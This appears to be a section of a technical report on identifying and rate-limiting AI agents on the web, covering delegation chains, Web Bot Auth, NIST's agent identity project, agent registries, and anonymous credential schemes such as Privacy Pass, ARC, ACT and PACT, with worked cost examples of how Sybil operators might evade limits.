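Suppose Alice allows her assistant to spend up to $300 on a flight before Friday, and the assistant passes the booking to a second agent with a limit of $200. The airline needs a signature for each step to trace the booking back to Alice. It also has to check that the second agent's permission falls within the assistant's and that neither permission has expired or been cancelled.

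Web Bot Auth doesn't provide this. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, Alice's agent signs a request and sends it to an airline through a remote browser, which adds a signature that covers the agent's. The airline can tell that the browser forwarded a request signed by the agent, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it. Meunier and Major leave delegation to a later specification. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the IETF held an exploratory session on delegation and traceability at its latest meeting in San Francisco.

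Even a complete chain gives limited protection. Someone who hijacks Alice's assistant can spend 300 dollars with her valid permission. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, therefore recommends that they also set their own limits, including spending caps and a fresh confirmation from the customer before anything unusual or irreversible. These limits apply even when an agent works inside the customer's own browser and the service can't tell the agent from the customer.

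The chain also has to start with a real, distinct user. Otherwise, as in the ABCD framework, an operator can invent a new user for each agent, and every permission will still pass the airline's check.

### NIST's project for companies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wants to find out how far existing standards can meet these needs. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), suggests OAuth for granting and delegating permissions. For identifying agents, it suggests SPIFFE, a framework that gives each running program a cryptographic identity, and SPIRE, software that implements SPIFFE and supports attestation of those programs.

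Much of the paper consists of open questions. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent should keep one identity or get a new one for each task, and whether that identity should depend on particular hardware, software or an organisation. They also ask how to revoke an agent's keys and how to trace its actions to the human who authorised them.

The project would begin with agents inside companies, such as those that manage calendars, respond to security alerts or write software. It would initially exclude outside agents from untrusted sources, though later stages might cover agents that serve the public or individuals. NIST plans to produce a practice guide and to build example systems in its laboratories from commercially available products.

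The comment period ended on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on 10 November, reports that NIST received over 600 formal responses. It still describes the project as planned.

NIST's initial scope is sensible because a company can require all its own agents to use the same system. That control also means the scope leaves out the Sybil problem, which arises when a site can't control who its visitors are. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems governed by one organisation, those run by several organisations under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. NIST would start with the first. Its guide could still help websites indirectly, because a company that knows which agent did what can give a useful answer when a site complains.

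### Registries as gatekeepers

Most website owners won't investigate every new agent themselves. They will probably rely on someone else's list of trusted agents, which gives whoever keeps it power over who can use the web. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signatures but objects to how Cloudflare decides which signers to trust. A service has to apply, follow Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and it can be removed if its traffic falls too far. A student with one well-behaved agent might send too few requests to qualify.

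Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the outcome. On 1 July 2025, the day it added signatures to its programme for verified bots, it began testing a service that lets websites charge crawlers for access, which they can do only if they know which crawler sent a request.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) presents a "two-tiered web", where trusted agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions, as a possible benefit of signatures. Agents in the lower tier could lose access to sites that their users can still visit by hand.

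Site owners have serious concerns too. In *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)*, which Rijo describes in detail, Cloudflare lists 14 problems that agents create for them. Sites may bear the cost of disputed purchases, or serve articles to agents without anyone seeing the ads. Agents work around the clock and in parallel, but many sites planned their capacity for human visitors. Blocking every agent will also become impractical if agents come to account for most visits.

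Agents could benefit from being recognisable too. A 2025 IETF presentation on reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots, described agents as "guilty by association" with other automation. Systems that fight abuse look for automation, so they tend to block useful agents along with harmful bots unless they can tell the two apart.

The objection is weak against Web Bot Auth itself, because anyone with a domain can publish a key without asking permission, and each site can keep its own list of trusted addresses. The objection is much stronger when thousands of sites follow one company's list, because a single mistaken refusal can then shut an agent out of all of them.

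Instead of relying on a list, a site could give every unknown address a small allowance, say ten requests a minute, and raise it over time. To stop an operator from multiplying the allowance by using many addresses, the site could limit all newcomers together to 1,000 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, ten honest newcomers could then use their full allowances. But if 1,000 Sybil addresses also arrived, an equal split would leave each honest newcomer with about one request a minute.

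The shared limit would protect the site at the expense of new agents. To protect both, someone has to check that the newcomers are distinct. That is the best argument for registries, but it doesn't justify relying on a single registry or requiring a minimum amount of traffic. Several registries with published criteria and a right of appeal could make the same checks with less power over the web. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose limiting bots without linking their requests to a particular sender.

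### What a misuse monitor gains

Signatures mainly reduce the number of legitimate agents a monitor has to investigate one by one. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 12,000 accounts from legitimate fleets along with 900 Sybils. If the fleets belonged to 40 companies, and each company signed under one verified address, reviewers could examine 40 companies instead of 12,000 accounts. Reviewers should not treat unknown addresses the same way, because a Sybil operator could sign correctly under 900 of them.

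A key directory's address is also a better basis for sharing warnings than an IP address, which many unrelated users may share. If one site catches a signed fleet stealing data, it can tell others which key directory to watch for. But Web Bot Auth has no built-in way to pass on such warnings, and an operator can escape them by moving to a new directory address. For shared services like Amazon's, the warning would also have to identify the customer.

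Signatures could also help websites and model providers combine what they know. Suppose someone uses an AI company's agent to place fraudulent orders at a shop. The shop can't see the instructions the agent was given. The company may have them but not know that the orders were fraudulent. If the agent signs its requests, the shop can save a signed request and the public key, then send both to the company as evidence of where the request came from.

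How much this proves depends on what the agent signed. If it signed the minimum that Web Bot Auth requires, the company could confirm only that its service had signed some request to the shop within a certain period. If the signature also covered the page and a hash of the order, the company could confirm the exact order and search its records for the account and prompts that produced it.

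## From 2025: rate limits that do not reveal the user

A signed request shows a site which service an agent belongs to, but blocking that service to stop one attacker also blocks its honest customers. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains that a site can't easily single out the attacker because an AI platform's agents share a small range of internet addresses and run the same software on the same kind of machine.

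The platform could add a user number to each Web Bot Auth signature. Cloudflare rejected this in 2025 as an unacceptable privacy risk and proposed *anonymous credentials* instead. A site can check that such a credential is valid and within its limit, but nobody can link separate uses of it to each other or to the holder. Cloudflare's newer Hashed User ID, however, does something similar to the user number.

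### Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass is the best-established system of this kind. According to Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), it began in 2018 as a way to reduce the number of Cloudflare CAPTCHAs that Tor users had to solve. Cloudflare now handles billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day, mostly for privacy relays, which hide users' internet addresses.

An agent collects a batch of tokens in advance and spends one on each request. Cloudflare suggests that the AI platform act as the attester. A user would log in, and the platform would let them collect, for example, 100 tokens an hour from an *issuer*, which signs them. Each token goes through five steps:

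1. The agent picks a random number, the nullifier.
2. It *blinds* the nullifier by combining it with a second random number, and sends the result to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs the blinded number without learning the nullifier.
4. The agent removes the blinding, which leaves a valid signature on the nullifier itself. The nullifier and the signature together form the token.
5. The agent sends the token with a request. The site checks the signature, checks that it has never seen this nullifier before, and stores it.

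A personhood credential's nullifier stays the same for one person at one site. Here the agent picks a new nullifier for every token, so a site can detect a reused token but can't recognise the person.

In one version of Privacy Pass, the blinding uses RSA signatures. The issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. To sign a number, it raises the number to the power d and takes the remainder after division by N. The agent hides its nullifier m with a random number r and sends

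m′ = m · rᵉ mod N

As a toy example, let N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. (A real N has over 600 digits, and the agent also scrambles the nullifier before this step.) With m = 5 and r = 2, the agent computes 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7. The issuer computes 7⁷ mod 33 = 28 and returns it. The agent divides by r and gets 14. To check the signature, the site computes 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, the nullifier. The issuer saw only the 7, which could equally have come from a nullifier of 13 with r = 4. Even with unlimited computing power, the issuer could not work out which nullifier the agent had chosen.

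Cloudflare finds that these tokens have three shortcomings for agents. Issuing each token takes about half a kilobyte of traffic, or 500 kilobytes for 1,000 requests. The tokens also can't enforce a separate limit at each site. A user who wants to make 100 requests at each of 50 sites needs 5,000 different tokens, because two sites that received the same token could compare nullifiers and link the visits. But the user could then use all 5,000 at one site. Finally, the issuer can't withdraw a token. If an attacker has 100 tokens and a site detects the attack on the second request, the site can refuse that request but can't recognise the other 98 tokens.

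### One credential for many requests

Two newer schemes replace the batch of tokens with a single credential. Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, describe ARC, which lets an agent make up to N requests with one credential. The agent holds a secret number k and gives each request to a site a different number j, from 0 to N − 1. It then sends a tag:

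t = H(site) / (k + j)

H converts the site's name into a point on an elliptic curve, and the division follows the curve's arithmetic. The agent also proves, without revealing k, that the tag comes from a valid credential and a permitted value of j. Different values of j give tags that look unrelated. After N requests the agent has to reuse a value, so the tag repeats and the site refuses it. H gives a different point for another site, so the agent can use all N values again there.

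Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) work more like a prepaid card with a balance that the shop can't read. In Schlesinger and Katz's *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (2026), an agent spends credits by revealing a nullifier and the number of credits the request requires, then proving that its hidden balance is large enough. The site checks that the nullifier is new, then helps the agent build a replacement credential with the remaining balance and a new nullifier, which is hidden from the site. The agent proves that the remaining balance isn't negative by showing that it fits in a fixed number of binary digits. Ten digits, for example, can represent only the numbers from 0 to 1,023.

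| | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Several requests at the same time | Yes | No, the agent has to wait for its replacement credential |
| A separate limit at each site from one credential | Yes | No |
| Higher prices for some requests | No | Yes |
| Withdrawal after abuse | No | Yes, the site refuses a replacement |
| Copies of a credential | Can share the allowance | Only the first copy to spend works |

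A company's 949 agents could all use one ARC credential at once, as long as no two used the same number. With ACT, they would have to take turns or hold 949 credentials. ACT therefore limits simultaneous activity as well as requests, for Sybil operators and honest fleets alike.

Cloudflare timed early versions of both schemes and two versions of Privacy Pass, one with RSA and a cheaper one called VOPRF. Its figures add up to the following for 1,000 requests, including the cost of issuing the tokens or credentials:

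| Scheme | Server time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass with RSA | 2.7 seconds | 810 kilobytes |
| Privacy Pass with VOPRF | 0.16 seconds | 160 kilobytes |
| ARC | 0.74 seconds | 290 kilobytes |
| ACT | 1.8 seconds | 2,000 kilobytes |

ARC and ACT make issuance much more efficient, but every request then needs a proof. ACT ends up sending more than twice as much data as the RSA tokens whose traffic Cloudflare wanted to reduce.

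Both schemes also require the site to hold the issuer's private key. A credential that Cloudflare issued would work only at sites behind Cloudflare, unless the designers switched to a less efficient version whose credentials anyone can check.

### Rescorla and Barnes's two layers

In April 2026, Rescorla and Barnes proposed a way to avoid the shared key. An independent attester checks the agent's operator, while each site issues its own ARC credentials.

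The operator first registers with the attester, which might require it to be a registered company, own a domain or pay 100 dollars. The attester then signs a statement that the operator has met its policy. On a first visit to a site, the agent gives a zero-knowledge proof that it holds such a statement. It also sends a nullifier that depends on the statement, the site's domain and the current time window, so the agent can't get a second credential from the same site in that window. The site then issues an ARC credential with a limit it chooses, which the agent uses for its requests. General-purpose zero-knowledge proofs are slow, so this design needs only one per site in each window.

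The site learns which attester vouched for the agent but nothing more about who it is. This holds even if the site acts as its own attester, as a large content network might. The site has to give the same limit to every client of an attester, because an unusual limit would make a client recognisable.

A site could use this to cap each agent's requests or to admit only agents whose attester imposes certain conditions. It couldn't keep a list of banned agents or audit what one agent does over time.

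### Where the drafts stand

The IETF has since dropped ARC. Its Privacy Pass working group adopted the scheme in October 2025, according to the history in IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, and stopped work on it on 22 July 2026. It stopped because it had failed to develop an attractive version that would keep requests unlinkable if someone built a large quantum computer, according to the history of Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood's (2026) draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, which expired in September.

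Patton (2026), in *Late binding with PQ privacy*, explains that a quantum computer could work backwards from a tag to the sum k + j. With a limit of 100, two tags from one credential would give sums less than 100 apart. Tags from different credentials would almost never give sums that close, because k is a random number of about 76 digits. Anyone who stored today's tags could therefore later link those from the same credential. Patton thinks such computers could arrive as early as 2029.

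ACT does not have this problem, because what the issuer sees is consistent with every possible nullifier, like the 7 in the RSA example. A quantum computer could still forge ACT credentials, but only once one exists, whereas lost privacy can't be restored. Patton also discusses repairing ARC by replacing the tag formula with a random polynomial. The work this takes grows in proportion to the rate limit, so Patton suggests using the repaired ARC only to start a new ACT balance at each site.

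In July, Rescorla and Barnes revised their draft to use ACT-based credentials and an architecture called MoLE, for "Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements". Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, who work at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, specify its protocols in *MoLE Protocols* (2026). MoLE had no working group when the IETF announced its mailing list. The February drafts of ACT were also individual proposals, due to expire in August. Cloudflare has published a demonstration of ACT, but none of these schemes is a finished standard.

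MoLE grew out of a workshop in May on Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a plan to build anonymous rate limits into web browsers. Schlesinger (2026) reports that the participants thought PACT should also cover AI agents that work in a browser. In June Cloudflare announced that it was developing PACT with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify.

In PACT, the attester is called an *anchor*. It could be any business that has something an attacker can't cheaply multiply; a VPN service, for example, has paying subscribers. The anchor gives each user a few endorsements. A *moderator*, usually the site itself, accepts an endorsement and issues the user a credential in exchange. The credential has a hidden balance that the moderator can raise or lower. The moderator learns that one of its accepted anchors vouched for the user, but not which one. An agent can use its owner's credentials, or the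 company that runs the agent can act as an anchor and vouch for it.

### The price of a million requests

Suppose a site allows 100 requests an hour per credential, and an operator wants to send it a million requests a day. One credential allows 2,400 requests a day, so the operator needs

1,000,000 / 2,400 ≈ 416.7

or 417 credentials. If the attester charges 100 dollars for each, they cost 41,700 dollars. This is Douceur's first lemma with money instead of computing power. If the attester charges only once and the operator continues for a year, the price works out at about 11 cents per thousand requests.

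As with any fee per identity, an honest fleet with the same demand pays the same as a scraper, so the limit restricts volume but does not distinguish operators by intent. A scraper that spreads out its requests can even pay less than an honest fleet in a hurry, because sending the same million requests within two hours would take 5,000 credentials and cost 500,000 dollars. A student whose agent makes ten requests a day would still pay 100 dollars for one credential, unless another attester offered a cheaper one and the site gave that attester's clients a lower limit.

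The price also depends on the cheapest attester that a site accepts. Under PACT, the moderator can't tell a strong anchor from a weak one, so it has to give users of both the same starting balance. Mozilla concludes that the moderator should set this balance to suit the weakest anchor. If one accepted anchor requires only a verified phone number, which costs about 10 cents, the 417 credentials would cost $41.70.

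Users without an endorsement could still get a credential by solving a CAPTCHA or creating an account. This avoids shutting out newcomers, but Mozilla reports that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people. The moderator would have to give these users a much smaller balance, because otherwise operators could skip the anchors.

### What misuse monitoring loses

Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that abuse controls that rely on knowing the abuser's identity are "incompatible with anonymous authentication". Cloudflare describes a similar conflict, in which a system can have only two of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. The web is decentralised and anonymous by default, and Cloudflare knows of no widely deployed system that makes the same party both anonymous and accountable.

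Most of the detection methods in earlier sections don't require a name, but the defender must be able to tell which requests came from the same account. In the earlier example, 10,000 campaign accounts each sent three suspicious requests a day instead of the usual two, and the campaign stood out once the defender had grouped its accounts. If nobody can link the requests, the defender sees only the site's daily total of suspicious requests. On a site with a million accounts, the campaign would raise that total from 2 million to 2.01 million, an increase of half a per cent that ordinary daily variation would probably hide.

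Model providers could face the same problem. Schlesinger and Katz suggest that providers sell credits for requests without keeping a usage history for each customer. This would keep a supplier from studying a company's work, but it would also hide who is distilling a model. The 28.8 million requests that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba came from 25,000 accounts over 45 days. With a limit of 100 requests an hour each, 267 anonymous credentials could have carried the same traffic for $26,700. The provider could still notice thousands of similar prompts, but it would have no accounts to trace or ban.

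A site that accepts anonymous credentials can still use internet addresses and browser fingerprints, although these reveal little about agents that all run on one platform. Once an agent signs in to buy something, the site can also link its actions through the customer's account. Anonymous credentials therefore hide the most on visits that need no account, such as reading pages and comparing prices, which made up most of the agent visits in Cequence's sample.

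### Holding the attester responsible

A site could recover some accountability by holding the attester responsible for its clients. If they caused too much abuse, the site could lower their limit or stop accepting the attester. But that would punish all the attester's honest clients, which is the problem Cloudflare set out to solve.

The attester would have to find the culprit itself. An attester that only checks company documents can't, because it doesn't see where its clients use their credentials. An AI platform often can, by matching the site's report of an abusive request with its records, but the site would have to trust the platform to investigate its paying customers. Users would have no privacy from the platform, though they have little today.

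PACT makes this harder by hiding the anchor. A Sybil operator could set up an anchor, persuade a moderator to accept it, and use it to vouch for thousands of its own agents. The moderator would see more abuse without knowing which anchor was responsible. Mozilla proposes that each user submit the anchor's name in encrypted pieces. Several servers would combine the pieces to calculate how much of the abuse came through each anchor, without revealing who had used it. Users would have to trust those servers not to pool their data. Mozilla says many of PACT's details and a thorough security analysis are still to come.

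### Links that appear only above the limit

In the April design, requests stay unlinkable as long as the agent stays within its limit. With a limit of 100, the 101st request has to reuse a number, so it has the same tag as an earlier one. The matching tags show the site that both requests came from one credential.

The site can detect a reused number mathematically, so it doesn't have to trust the agent or the attester to count correctly. But an operator with 417 credentials can easily program its agents to stop using each one at the limit of 100. The links would mostly expose careless agents, such as one that crashes, forgets which numbers it has used and starts again from 0. The links enforce the limit but give a misuse monitor almost no other information.

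### Withdrawing a credential

ACT lets a site distinguish between operators to some extent, because the site can deduct more credits for bad behaviour. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) describes how a site can hold some credits during a request and return any unused ones.

Attackers posing as a consumer agent made 414,210 visits in one week to test stolen passwords. Under a flat limit of 100 requests an hour, they would have needed only 25 credentials, costing 2,500 dollars. Each credential could instead get 100 credits an hour, with the site holding 20 for every sign-in attempt and returning 19 if the password is right. Each credential would then allow only five failures an hour, so the attackers would need 494 credentials, costing 49,400 dollars. A customer who mistypes a password twice would lose 40 credits and could still sign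 in.

The hidden balance also lets a site penalize repeated suspicious requests without learning which ones came from the same user. Cloudflare warns that blocking a user over one request is risky, since attacks often become apparent only over many requests. With ACT, the site can lower the balance a little for each suspicious request, so a persistent attacker runs out of credits. For clear attacks, the site can refuse to return a replacement credential.

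This works only if individual requests look suspicious. If 500 agents pose as separate customers and each recommends the same product once, no single request gives the site a reason to charge more.

Withdrawal also works on one credential at a time. A site that withdraws one of the operator's 417 credentials learns nothing about the other 416, whereas a provider that catches one fraudulent account can look for others with the same payment card. If the site caught each credential after ten days on average, the operator would spend about 4,170 dollars a day on replacements. In the April design, the operator might not have to buy replacements at all, because the attester's statement remains valid and the holder can use it to get another credential from the same site in the next time window.

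In return, agents have to trust the site. Schlesinger and Meunier point out that an agent has no cryptographic recourse if the site accepts its credits and then refuses a replacement. An honest company could complain, but it would have to tell the site which request it made and so lose its anonymity for that request.

### Borrowed allowances

Rescorla and Barnes note that two clients that use different sites can get around the limit by trading allowances. Suppose Alice's agent visits only an airline and Bob's visits only a bookshop, and each is allowed 100 requests an hour at each site. If they trade the allowances they don't need, Alice's agent can make 200 requests an hour at the airline and Bob's can make 200 at the bookshop. Neither site detects the trade, because every credential stays within its limit.

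An operator could do this on a much larger scale. If an attester has 10,000 clients, their combined allowance at the airline is 24 million requests a day. The operator needs to borrow credentials from only 417 of them, about 4 per cent, and many may never visit the airline themselves. Each lender could use the attester's statement to get a credential from the airline, pass on that credential, and keep the statement for other sites. Rent might therefore be well below the attester's 100-dollar fee. ACT can't stop a client from giving a credential away, though it does stop two people from spending copies of the same one.

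A shared moderator would give Bob more reason to refuse a borrower. Under PACT, many sites can use the same moderator and share one limit, so a borrower who used up Bob's balance at the airline would also use it up at the bookshop. If the borrower behaved badly, Bob would lose access at every site the moderator covers. This protection grows as more sites rely on one moderator, but so does the moderator's power. Mozilla acknowledges this risk of centralisation and relies on each site's freedom to choose another moderator.
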